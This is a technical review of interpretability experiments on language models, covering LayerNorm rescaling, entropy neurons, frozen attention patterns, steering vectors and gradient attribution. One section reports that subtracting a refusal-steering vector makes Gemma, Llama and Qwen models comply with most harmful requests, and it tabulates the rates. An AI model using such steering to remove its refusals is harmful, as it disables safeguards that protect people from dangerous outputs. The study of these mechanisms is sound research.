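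Averaged over tokens, the LayerNorm scale restored around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers of several models. Rushing and Nanda also describe this figure in their discussion as up to 30% of the self-repair, but they calculated it by dividing by the direct effect. The two fractions can differ, as in the invented example, where the scale accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

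They warn that the estimate shows that the scale contributes but doesn't establish a typical amount. The ratio for a single token can be extreme because the rescaling term depends on the size of the whole logit and may be several times the head's own effect. To get a usable average, they set negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 100% to 100%. For example, ratios of −50%, 20% and 400% would average 123% before this clipping and 40% after it.

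Clipping makes the average ambiguous. A result of 30% could mean that the scale restores about 30% of the effect on most tokens or, as Rushing and Nanda point out, more than the whole effect on about 30% of tokens. Setting negative ratios to zero also hides the cases in which rescaling made the loss worse, which raises the average.

### Freezing every scale while looking for backup heads

Rescaling might also make ordinary heads look like backups. Removing the IOI name movers reduces the norm of the residual stream, so each remaining head's output has more weight after normalisation, and ablating that head may do more damage than before. *Conditional Co-Ablation* scores heads on this kind of growth in effect, so it also tests how much of the growth comes from LayerNorm. It repeats all the ablations with the scale, or both the scale and the mean, frozen at every LayerNorm of GPT-2 small.

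They again measured how often the score ranked a known backup above another head, a figure known as the AUC.

| LayerNorm during the ablations | AUC |
|---|---|
| recomputed | 0.941 |
| scale frozen | 0.983 |
| scale and mean frozen | 0.978 |

Freezing the scale made the backups easier to find. The known backups' average growth fell from 0.076 to 0.062, so roughly a fifth of their apparent growth depended on normalisation. The average for the other heads fell about twice as far, from about zero (−0.001) to −0.030, which widened the gap between the two groups.

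This is good evidence that the backup heads' response is not just rescaling. However, it comes from one circuit with eight known backups, and from zero ablation, which tends to change the scale most. The experiment also froze all 25 LayerNorms together, so the improvement could come from freezing the final scale, the scales inside the network, or both.

### Deleting the largest entries of the stream

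Freezing the scale doesn't always make an intervention less disruptive. Many language models have massive activations, a few entries of the residual stream that exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude, mostly at the first token and other positions that attract a lot of attention. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that in models that alternate between linear and full attention, these entries peak just before each full attention layer.

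Deleting such an entry changes the scale drastically. If a stream has 100 entries, of which one is 100 and the others are 1, its RMS is about 10, so the ordinary entries are about 0.1 after normalisation. If a researcher sets the large entry to zero, the RMS falls to about 1 and the other 99 normalised entries rise tenfold, to about 1. Freezing the denominator keeps them at about 0.1, so the only change is the loss of the large entry.

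Su and colleagues set the four largest entries of the first token's stream to zero at the input of every full attention layer in two models, with about 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on four tasks that require finding information in a text.

| Model | Nothing deleted | Deleted, denominator recomputed | Deleted, denominator frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340M | 28.91% | 4.49% | 15.23% |
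| 1.3B | 47.07% | 28.91% | 22.27% |

The rescaling caused a good part of the damage in the 340M model but reduced the damage in the 1.3B model. Its effect also varied by task. Freezing the denominator in the 1.3B model lowered accuracy on three tasks but raised it from 11.72% to 21.09% on the fourth, which used questions from the Natural Questions dataset. In the 340M model, freezing the denominator raised accuracy on SWDE, a task of extracting fields from web pages, from 2.34% to 29.69%, close to the 30.47% without any deletion.

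The two models were trained on different amounts of data, 20 billion and 100 billion tokens, so their size may not explain the contrast. Su and colleagues fixed the denominator only where they deleted entries, and let every later normalisation recompute. They took the frozen value from the edited run just before each deletion, so from the second deletion onwards it already reflected the earlier ones. The experiment therefore tests whether the immediate rescaling explains the damage, but does not measure a direct effect. Rescaling explains some of the damage in the smaller model, but even with the denominator frozen, both models stayed far below their normal accuracy. When four random entries were deleted instead, the results barely changed.

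### Neurons that work through the final scale

In the experiments so far, the researcher's intervention changed the scale. Some components also change it during normal operation, apparently as their main function.

The final MLP of many language models contains a few neurons with large output weights that hardly affect the logits directly. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so weights with no use should shrink. Earlier researchers named these neurons "entropy neurons" after finding that activating them changes the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these neurons change the entropy.

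The explanation starts with the unembedding, the matrix that turns GPT-2 small's 768-entry stream into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to order the stream's directions by how strongly the unembedding passes them on. The strength drops sharply to almost zero around the 755th direction, so about a dozen directions barely affect the logits, even though the matrix has enough outputs for every direction to influence some token. The paper calls these directions the effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into it.

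Such a neuron makes the stream longer without promoting any token. In the formula for a change of scale, its frozen effect $D$ is close to zero, so almost all that remains is

$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit}$$

Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which gives them probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If a neuron writes into the null space and increases the scale by 25%, the logits become 3.2, 1.6 and 0, and the probabilities become 80.5%, 16.2% and 3.3%. The order of the tokens is the same, but the model is less confident. With the scale frozen, the probabilities wouldn't change, and the neuron would seem to have no effect.

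### The mediation experiment

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by treating the final scale as a mediator. They set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured how much the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) changed with the scale recomputed and with the scale frozen. If $r$ is the final stream, $r^{-i}$ is the stream after the ablation of neuron $i$, and $\mathcal{L}(r, S)$ is the loss when the model divides $r$ by $S$, then

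$$\text{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{L}(r, S) - \mathcal{L}(r^{-i}, S')\big|, \qquad \text{DE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{L}(r, S) - \mathcal{L}(r^{-i}, S)\big|$$

Both formulas average over tokens. The neurons are in the last layer, so no other component can respond to them, and any difference between the total effect (TE) and the direct effect (DE) must come from the LayerNorm scale.

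They compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small with 100 random neurons from the same layer, on 25,600 tokens of web text. The total and direct effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons. They differed substantially for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Freezing the final scale therefore barely changes the measured effect of a typical neuron, but it misses most of the effect of some entropy neurons.

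Stolfo and colleagues calculated $1 - \text{DE}/\text{TE}$ for every neuron in the layer as the fraction of its effect that runs through LayerNorm. This fraction was largest for the neurons that write most heavily into the null space. They found the same relationship in LLaMA2 7B, and broadly consistent results in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B. The fraction is useful for ranking neurons, but it isn't a true share, because it is negative when the scale partly cancels a neuron's direct effect and makes DE larger than TE.

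Mean ablation removes only the part of the neuron's activation that varies with the text, so the effect that Stolfo and colleagues measured comes from that variation. Zero ablation would also have included the effect of removing the neuron's constant contribution.

### What entropy neurons do on ordinary text

Neuron 2378 in layer 11 is one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average and examined the loss on individual tokens. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but it prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting spike in the loss.

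Repeated text gives a clearer case, because a model can confidently predict a passage it has already seen. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100 sequences, each made of 100 tokens of web text followed by a repeat of the same tokens. During the repeat, they limited each entropy neuron to its average activation from the first occurrence. For neuron 2378, this lowered the output entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron normally reduces much of the extra confidence that repetition produces.

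The neuron gets this information from attention heads. Forcing an induction head to attend only to the first token of the sequence effectively switches it off. Doing this to head 5.1 alone substantially reduced the neuron's activation, and switching off heads 5.5 and 6.9 as well brought it close to its level on text without repetition.

Induction heads influence the model's confidence partly through an entropy neuron and the final normalisation scale. Freezing the scale or using direct logit attribution would miss the last step of this path. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating the corresponding neurons changed the entropy of the output but rarely the predicted token, so measuring accuracy would show little of the effect even with the scale recomputed.

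### GPT-2 models without LayerNorm

Normalisation can also be studied by retraining a model without it. Baroni and colleagues replaced the variable scale in GPT-2 models with a constant, the average scale over the tokens in the training batches, so that each LayerNorm became a linear function. Doing this to every LayerNorm at once broke the model irreparably, so they removed the LayerNorms one by one and fine-tuned the model on web text between removals. They began with the LayerNorms in front of the MLPs, followed by those for the queries and keys, then the values, and finally the unembedding.

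The failure when all the normalisation was removed at once suggests that freezing scales at an average value in an unmodified model is risky. GPT-2 depends on the scale varying between tokens. Freezing each scale at the value recorded for the same token avoids the problem.

The procedure took 300 steps for GPT-2 small and 800 for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), with about half a million tokens per step. Baroni and colleagues compared each resulting model with the original and with a control that was fine-tuned for just as long but kept its LayerNorms. On a filtered sample of the Pile, the models without LayerNorm had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the original or the control, whichever had the lower loss. Further fine-tuning didn't close the gap.

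Next, they measured how far direct logit attribution is from the effect of removing a head's output and recomputing the final scale. For every head in GPT-2 small, they calculated both for the correct next token on 1,000 sequences of text, and expressed the average difference as a percentage of the average effect:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{mean}\,|\text{DLA} - \text{DE}|}{\text{mean}\,|\text{DE}|}$$

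| Version of GPT-2 small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| fine-tuned, without LayerNorm | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The last row is zero because freezing a constant scale and recomputing it are the same operation. This result confirms that the removal worked but adds nothing about the original model. The 49% is more informative because it shows that the choice between freezing and recomputing makes a large difference for heads in a model people actually study. Stolfo and colleagues found no such difference for random neurons, probably because a single neuron usually adds much less to the residual stream than a head does.

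Baroni and colleagues got the 49% figure by subtracting each head's whole output, which is zero ablation with all other components held fixed. Replacing the output with an average, or with the head's output on another text, would probably give a smaller gap, because the length of the residual stream usually changes less. The figure is also an average over all heads, so it doesn't show whether the error is similar for most of them or comes mainly from a few, or how much it changes their ranking.

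### Attribution patching did not improve

Baroni and colleagues expected that removing LayerNorm would also make attribution patching more accurate. They compared its estimates with activation patching on 480 IOI prompts, replacing the residual stream before each block, where the estimates are known to be poor. The estimates for the model without LayerNorm were no better than those for the fine-tuned control. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

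This suggests that the errors come mainly from other nonlinear operations, such as the attention softmax and the MLPs. But replacing the entire stream is a very large change, and any linear estimate of its effect is likely to be poor. LayerNorm could still account for more of the error when the researcher changes only one head.

### Confidence neurons after the removal

Baroni and colleagues used the same models for a second test of entropy neurons, which they call confidence neurons. They identified the same top three neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the version without LayerNorm. These neurons kept their large weights after fine-tuning and still wrote mostly into the null space.

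In the original model, mean-ablating all three neurons lowered output entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effects were similar but weaker in the control. In the model without LayerNorm, neither entropy nor loss changed. Stolfo and colleagues froze the scale in an otherwise unmodified model, while Baroni and colleagues removed it by retraining. Consistent results from two such different methods are strong evidence that these neurons act through the scale. In GPT-2 XL, however, ablating the top three neurons moved the model's confidence in the opposite direction.

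The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the confidence neurons explains only part of this. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three of these neurons in the GPT-2 small control, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

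The problem was extreme in GPT-2 XL. On the unfiltered Pile, the version without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, although its median loss was close to the original model's. Three of the 10,000 text samples caused the high average. They contained tokens, such as tabs and form feeds, that did not occur in the fine-tuning text, and the loss on some of the tokens that followed was in the millions. LayerNorm makes losses this large impossible because it fixes the length of the vector passed to the unembedding (apart from the gains and biases), which limits the size of the logits.

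### A fine-tuned model is a different model

Removing LayerNorm also changed other aspects of the model's behaviour. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position grows to a length of about 3,600, far longer than at other positions. Without LayerNorm, its length stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. The control also differed from the original, as its confidence neurons had become less effective.

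Direct logit attribution in a model without LayerNorm is exact for that model only. The corresponding head in the original GPT-2 could write something different, or depend on the large vector at the first position in a way that the fine-tuned head does not. Baroni and colleagues suggest using their models as stand-ins for the originals, but with caution. Repeating the main ablations in the original model is a simple way to check whether a finding carries over.

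### Side effect or part of the computation

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models learn to self-repair. After finding that changes in the LayerNorm scale contribute to self-repair, they concluded that this contribution looks like a side effect of the ablation, which would occur whether or not training favoured it. They suspect that more of what researchers call self-repair could have similar explanations, although LayerNorm can't account for all of it.

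The results from *Conditional Co-Ablation* fit this view, since rescaling mostly added growth unrelated to backup heads. Baroni and colleagues go further and conclude from the small rise in loss that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. Their experiment shows that a GPT-2 model can learn to work without a variable scale, but the original models may still use one, as their own results on confidence suggest.

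Entropy neurons are the main evidence for treating the scale as part of the computation. Their activation depends on the text, they have large weights despite weight decay, and they reduce the model's loss when it is confidently wrong. None of these findings depends on an unnatural ablation. But the evidence covers only a small number of neurons, and it doesn't show that an attention head that lengthens the residual stream serves the same function. Ablating a head whose output points in the same direction as the rest of the stream would change the scale even if the model made no use of the change.

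Both views can therefore be right about different components. The evidence so far mostly supports the side-effect view for attention heads and clearly supports the other view for entropy neurons.

If the change in scale is a side effect, a researcher should keep it out of the measurement. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing LayerNorm during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation, and mention path patching as another option. Path patching removes the rescaling only if the researcher also freezes the scale at the receiver, which the version by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues does not do. Resample ablation alone isn't enough either, since the scale still fell on about 91% of the selected tokens for head 11.2.

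If the scale is part of the computation, the researcher should recompute it and choose a metric that reflects confidence, such as the loss or the entropy. Mean ablation works well here because it leaves a component's constant contribution in place. For the final scale, it is usually worth measuring the effect both with the scale frozen and with it recomputed. Both measurements need only the saved final residual stream and the component's output, so the second adds almost no compute. Components for which the two results differ greatly are worth examining further.

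Freezing the scales inside the network is harder, because it can itself create unnatural inputs. In the two-dimensional example, dividing the remaining stream (3, 1) by the old scale of 4 gives a vector with an RMS of 0.56, whereas RMSNorm would always give 1 before the gains. At the end of the network this is harmless, since the unembedding is linear and a shorter vector just gives smaller logits. But an MLP or an attention softmax may respond to such an input in ways that no text would produce. This may be why freezing the denominator made the damage worse in Su and colleagues' 1.3B model, though their experiment doesn't test that explanation.

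## Experiments that freeze only attention patterns

If a researcher freezes only the attention patterns after an altered component, the measurement excludes any effect the component has by changing later queries or keys.

### What freezing hides in an induction head

In the simple induction circuit described earlier, on text of the form A B ... A, the early head's mark on B becomes part of B's key and so determines how much the induction head attends to B. The induction head copies the token's identity from B's value.

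Suppose the induction head gives B a weight of 0.9, and copying B at full weight would add 5 to B's logit, so the head contributes 4.5. Ablating the early head removes the mark. If the pattern is recomputed, the weight drops to 0.1 and the contribution to 0.5, which lowers the logit by 4.0. If the pattern is frozen, the logit doesn't change. Deleting the token's identity from B's value lowers the logit by 4.5 in the intact circuit, whether or not the pattern is frozen.

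When attention patterns are frozen, the early head appears to have no role in the prediction, although induction fails without it. The S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit would also lose most of their measured effect, because they act on the name movers' queries.

### Which changes can move a pattern

Some changes to queries and keys leave the pattern as it was, because the softmax ignores a constant added to every score in a row. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, apply this to steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. If a researcher adds $\lambda r$ to a head's query, the gap between its scores for positions $j$ and $j'$ changes by

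$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\; r \cdot (k_j - k_{j'})$$

The attention pattern changes only if $r$ overlaps with the differences between keys. Adding one vector $c$ to every key adds the same $q \cdot c/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ to every score in a row, and *DISCO* (2025) proves that this leaves the attention weights unchanged. Adding $c$ to every value adds $c$ to the weighted sum whatever the pattern is, because the weights sum to one.

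Adding the same vector at every position therefore has its full effect through the values and none through the keys. These results are exact only for vectors added directly to the queries, keys or values. A vector added to the residual stream is first normalised, which divides it by a different scale at each position. Many models also rotate their keys according to position, so a vector added before the rotation no longer shifts all scores equally.

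### Patching queries, keys and values separately

A direct way to compare the routes is to replace one input of a head at a time. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, using Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes both images and text. Each image was a strip of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside it. The model had to name the letter inside one shape, such as the star.

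The researchers copied activations from a source run into a target run. Both runs had the same shapes, but the order of the shapes, the shape in the question and the letters differed, so the target's answer showed what the patch had transferred. The researchers patched heads at the word that names the shape, where the model determines which panel the question refers to. In all four cases below, the answer is a letter from the target's image.

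| Copied from the source | Letter the target gave | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| queries of 8 heads | the one inside the shape the source asked about | 81.0% |
| image keys of 8 heads | the one in the panel where the source image has the target's shape | 83.1% |
| both | the one in the panel that answers the source's question | 95.0% |
| image values of 16 heads | its original answer | 95.4% |

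For the key patch, Gandikota and colleagues recomputed one head's scores for the image, using the target's query and the source's keys. They left its values, its scores for the text and all other heads unchanged. In this model, each group of four heads shares keys, so overwriting the keys themselves would also have altered the other three heads in the group.

So at this word, queries and keys carry the information, and the image values hardly matter. Later in the network, 16 other heads bring the result to the last token through their values. Patching those values alone moved the answer to the source's panel in 87.5% of cases. Another 32 heads at the last token use the result in their queries to find the panel, then read the letter through their values.

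The queries of these 32 heads were essential. When the researchers patched in a different panel at the shape word but held the 32 heads' queries at their original values, the target kept its original answer in 98.4% of cases. When they held random heads' queries instead, the patched panel still determined the answer in 86.5% of cases. Freezing all attention patterns in this model would therefore hide most of the effect of changing "star" to "heart", because the last heads would keep attending to the old panel.

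### Steering a model with its unsteered patterns

For other interventions, attention patterns make little difference. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studies a vector that controls whether a model refuses a request. Adding the vector to the residual stream at every token makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

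To generate each token of an answer, they first ran the model without steering on the text so far and saved its attention weights at every layer. They then ran it with steering on the same text, using the saved weights in place of its own. In a separate experiment, they froze the value vectors in the same way. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that the steered model answered unsafely. Without steering, this was at most 4%.

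| Model | Nothing frozen | Patterns frozen | Values frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 74% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 83% | 70% | 33% |

Across these tests and the ones on harmless requests, freezing the patterns weakened the steering by an average of 8.83 percentage points, compared with 64.00 for freezing the values.

The design favours the value route because the steering vector is added at every token, so values carry it regardless of the attention pattern. The saved patterns come from a model run on text the steered model has already generated, so after a few words they partly reflect the steering. This applies equally to the saved values, so it doesn't explain the gap between freezing patterns and freezing values. Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, and other behaviours could depend more on where the model attends.

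Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found a similar division for a vector trained to improve mathematical reasoning. They added the vector just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Within that layer, adding it only to any single head's queries or keys had little effect, but adding it only to the values of one particular head matched the full gain. Adding the vector after attention instead preserved over half of the gain, and a new vector trained at that point recovered all of it.

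In Llama3.1-8B, no single head or projection accounted for the gain from attention, though bypassing attention preserved about 70% of the total gain. Sinii and colleagues changed queries and keys one head at a time, so they could have missed attention patterns that matter only when several shift together.

Steering can also depend entirely on attention patterns. The steering vectors that Luo and colleagues study act on queries, so they would have no effect if the patterns were frozen. When they removed the parts of these vectors that move attention the most, the steering largely disappeared. Removing the directions behind just 20% of the variation in the keys was enough. The same shifts in attention also made the model worse at unrelated tasks, so the researchers then blocked only the shifts that draw attention away from heavily attended tokens.

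*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports a case in which the steering vector affects more than the queries, yet nearly all of its effect comes through the attention patterns. The experiments use looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, and swap patterns between a steered and an unsteered run while each run keeps its own values. One of these models, Ouro, gave 251 correct answers out of 256 with full steering and none without steering. It gave 248 when the unsteered run used the steered patterns, and none when the steered run used the unsteered patterns.

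In another looped model, attention patterns from the steered run raised the unsteered run's accuracy from 39.2% to only 61.6%, so the values or other parts of the state must also have mattered. The effect of freezing patterns therefore varies widely, even among steering edits.

### Second-order effects in CLIP

With frozen patterns, a researcher can write the effect of a component as a formula instead of running an ablation. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, did this for a model that matches images with text. CLIP's image encoder is a transformer that produces its output at one extra position, the class token. The direct effects of its MLPs on the output are almost constant across images, so Gandelsman and colleagues looked at what each neuron contributes through one later attention head. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$ and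 image $I$, this second-order effect is

$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l' > l}\, \sum_{h}\, \sum_{i} p_i(I)\; a_i^{l',h}(I)\;\, P\, W_{VO}^{l',h}\, w_n$$

Here $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$, and $a_i^{l',h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to that position in head $h$ of layer $l'$. $w_n$ is the vector the neuron writes, $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $P$ projects the result to the output.

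The attention weights and normalisation scales keep their values from the unmodified run on the same image, and the scales enter the full formula as fixed multipliers. The sum leaves out effects through later MLPs, paths through two or more heads, and any effect the neuron has on queries and keys.

In layer 9 of the ViT-B-32 version of CLIP, replacing all neurons' second-order effects with their averages reduced ImageNet classification accuracy to 29.6%. Averaging the neurons' activations and recomputing everything afterwards reduced it only to 52.3%. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to self-repair. That is plausible, but attention patterns, later MLPs and LayerNorm scales could all change in the second experiment, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the repair came from attention.

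They also found that each neuron's second-order effect lies mostly along a single direction, which let them describe the neuron in words. The main direction explained 48.2% of the variance, compared with 11.0% when everything was recomputed. Freezing guarantees some of this simplicity, because with fixed patterns and scales a neuron can write in only one direction through each later head, and the image affects only the amount.

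### Restoring whole attention outputs

Some experiments that seem to freeze only attention patterns freeze more than the patterns. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) perturbed the residual stream in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M. They either rotated each vector without changing its length (an angular perturbation) or changed only its length (a magnitude perturbation), moving the vector the same distance in both cases. They then restored activations from the unperturbed run and measured how much of the added loss disappeared.

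| Perturbation | Added loss | Recovered by restoring attention | Recovered by restoring LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| angular | about 3.6 | 28.4% | 13.7% |
| magnitude | about 0.7 | 15.2% | 29.9% |

In the attention experiment, Vardhan and Teja restored the complete outputs of the attention layers, although they describe it as repairing attention patterns. The 28.4% therefore includes the effect of restoring values, so it doesn't measure how much of the damage came from changed patterns.

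The LayerNorm experiment restored even more, replacing the normalised vectors that the attention layers and MLPs read so that both would produce their undisturbed outputs in those layers. The two restorations overlap, so their percentages don't divide the damage between an attention route and a LayerNorm route. The percentages are also of very different totals. Restoring LayerNorm removed about 0.5 of the loss from angular perturbations but only 0.2 of the loss from magnitude ones.

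Attention probably matters less after a change in the vector's length because LayerNorm cancels a rescaling of the whole vector before the queries and keys are computed. Restoring attention recovered 23.8% of the angular damage and 2.0% of the magnitude damage in Pythia-1.4B, but the order reversed in OPT-1.3B, where it recovered 27.0% and 34.4%.

### When the softmax compensates

Recomputing patterns can also hide an effect. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a head that reads similar information from two places, with attention weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and values (1, 1, 0). Removing a score gives its position no weight, and the softmax divides the attention among the others.

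| Scores removed | New weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |
| first | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| second | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| first and second | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

Each score seems irrelevant when removed alone, but removing both changes the output completely. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Unlike the self-repair described earlier, it happens within one head and doesn't require a later component.

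Gradients miss the effect too. Let $a_j$ be the score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight after the softmax, $z$ a logit and $g_j = \partial z/\partial s_j$. The derivative of the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k) = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k\, g_k\Big)$$

The second form follows because the weights sum to one. It shows that a score matters only to the extent that its position's contribution differs from the average of what the head already reads. In the example, with $z$ as the output, the first position has $g_1 = 1$ and the average is also 1, so the gradient is zero.

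Edin and colleagues also prove a bound for less tidy cases. Suppose that all positions with a weight above some small $\epsilon$ have the same $g$. For any such position $j$, the differences from the other heavily weighted positions are zero, and every remaining $s_k$ is at most $\epsilon$. Therefore

$$\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}\right| \le \epsilon\, s_j \sum_{k:\, s_k \le \epsilon} |g_j - g_k|$$

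With weights of (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and the same values, the gradient for the first score is 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098, about 1% of the gradient for the first weight.

To see how common this is, they took the 1% of attention weights with the largest $g_j s_j$ in several language models. They counted a case if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and their $g$ values varied by less than 10% of the mean. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone.

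The counts show that the problem also occurs outside artificial examples. However, they depend on thresholds that Edin and colleagues chose for convenience, and they don't measure how much of a model's behaviour depends on these cases.

Freezing the attention pattern prevents attention from compensating for an ablation, but it doesn't reveal the effects that the compensation masked. In the example, ablating a component that supplies only the first position's key has no effect when the pattern is recomputed, because attention moves to the second position. Ablating it also has no effect when the pattern is frozen, because the frozen pattern doesn't depend on the keys. To detect the component's effect, the researcher has to ablate it together with whatever supplies the second key. A component that supplies both keys is easier to find, since ablating it with the pattern recomputed changes the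 output.

Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the joint effect is the right quantity only if the upstream change would alter several of the scores together. Their gradient method assumes that it always would, an assumption they call naive.

### Masking a score or deleting a weight

Freezing all the scores in a row and freezing the resulting weights are the same intervention, because equal scores give equal weights. The difference matters when a researcher changes only some positions. If $o = \sum_k s_k v_k$ is the head's weighted sum, removing position $j$ changes it as follows:

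$$\text{delete the weight: } -s_j v_j \qquad\qquad \text{mask the score: } \frac{s_j}{1 - s_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

Deleting an attention weight after the softmax removes what the head copied from that position and leaves the rest unchanged. The remaining weights then no longer sum to one, which never happens in normal operation. Masking a score before the softmax scales up the other weights so that they sum to one. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to one position, masking that position multiplies every other weight by ten. In an example from Edin and colleagues, deleting the first weight lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, but masking the first score leaves it at 1.

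Gandikota and colleagues masked attention to all text in the 16 heads that carry information to the last token. The model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they masked random heads. This is strong evidence that the model depends on those 16 heads, but masking also made them attend more to the image, which could explain some of the drop. Deleting the attention weights on text instead of masking would test this.

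Deleting a weight is also easier to implement. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out that multiplying the stored value at a position by a number is equivalent to multiplying its weight after the softmax by the same number, so setting the value to zero deletes the weight. This works with fast attention code that never builds the full matrix of weights. Most pattern-freezing experiments change scores or weights directly, which requires slower code that builds the matrix.

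A partial freeze raises the same issue. If a researcher fixes the attention weights on some positions and lets the others change, the weights may no longer sum to one, and the result depends on whether and how the researcher renormalises them.

### When frozen patterns are a fair approximation

Freezing attention patterns can miss about the same share of an intervention's effect however small the intervention is, because the value and pattern terms of a head's response shrink at the same rate.

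Freezing is a better approximation when the pattern term is small. The term is small when an edit adds nearly the same vector at every position, as refusal steering does, or when the positions a head might read hold similar values, so that moving attention between them has little effect. It can also be small when an edit replaces most of what later heads copy. This may be why most of the effect of swapping a whole hidden state survived freezing in *Whose Effect Is It?*.

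The approximation fails on tasks where the model has to find the right position, such as induction, indirect object identification (IOI), reading a letter from a requested panel, or the task on which Ouro was steered. With frozen patterns, a researcher can still trace what the model copied from that position, but not how the model found it. Attribution graphs have the same limitation.

Swapping only the attention patterns between two runs, as in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, is a good check before freezing them. If the new patterns reproduce much of the effect with the old values, freezing the patterns would remove something the researcher needs to measure. A null result is weaker evidence, because the new patterns may matter only in combination with the new values. Running the old patterns with the new values tests for that.

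## Freezing in the backward pass: benchmarks of gradient methods

Most of the experiments so far needed a new run of the model for every component tested. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, each of which can act at every token position, so testing them all this way is slow. Attribution patching replaces the extra runs with an estimate. If $c$ is a component's output, $c'$ its replacement and $m$ the metric, then

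$$\text{estimated effect} = (c' - c) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial c}$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for all components. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head at each position for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

A researcher can freeze a scale or an attention pattern in this calculation by applying a stop-gradient, which treats it as a constant during differentiation. The forward pass doesn't change, so the model still produces its normal logits, but the gradient no longer includes effects that pass through the frozen quantity. The reference run is always the one on which the researcher takes the gradient.

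### What a stop-gradient removes

Many methods multiply the gradient by a component's output instead of by a change in that output. This product, gradient × input, estimates how much the component contributes. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a component writes (1, 3), the rest of the stream is (3, 1) and the logit is 1.

| Final scale in the backward pass | Component | Rest of the stream | Sum |
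|---|---|---|---|
| differentiated | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| constant | +0.25 | +0.75 | 1 |

If the LayerNorm scale is held constant, the contributions equal direct logit attribution and add up to the logit. They always add up to zero if the gradient also passes through the scale, because multiplying the whole residual stream by a positive constant doesn't change the normalised output.

For an attention head with scores $a_s$, weights $A_s$, values $v_s$ and output $o$, the contributions of its inputs are

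$$\underbrace{\sum_s A_s v_s}_{\text{values}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_s A_s a_s (v_s - o)}_{\text{queries}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_s A_s a_s (v_s - o)}_{\text{keys}}$$

The query and key terms are equal, and each is the covariance of the scores and the values under the attention pattern. Suppose a head has scores of 1.39 and 0, which give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and reads values of 2 and 0, so its output is 1.6. The values contribute 1.6, and the queries and keys contribute 0.44 each, so the total of 2.49 is larger than the output. A stop-gradient on the pattern removes the query and key terms and leaves 1.6, which equals the output.

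### Rules that make contributions add up

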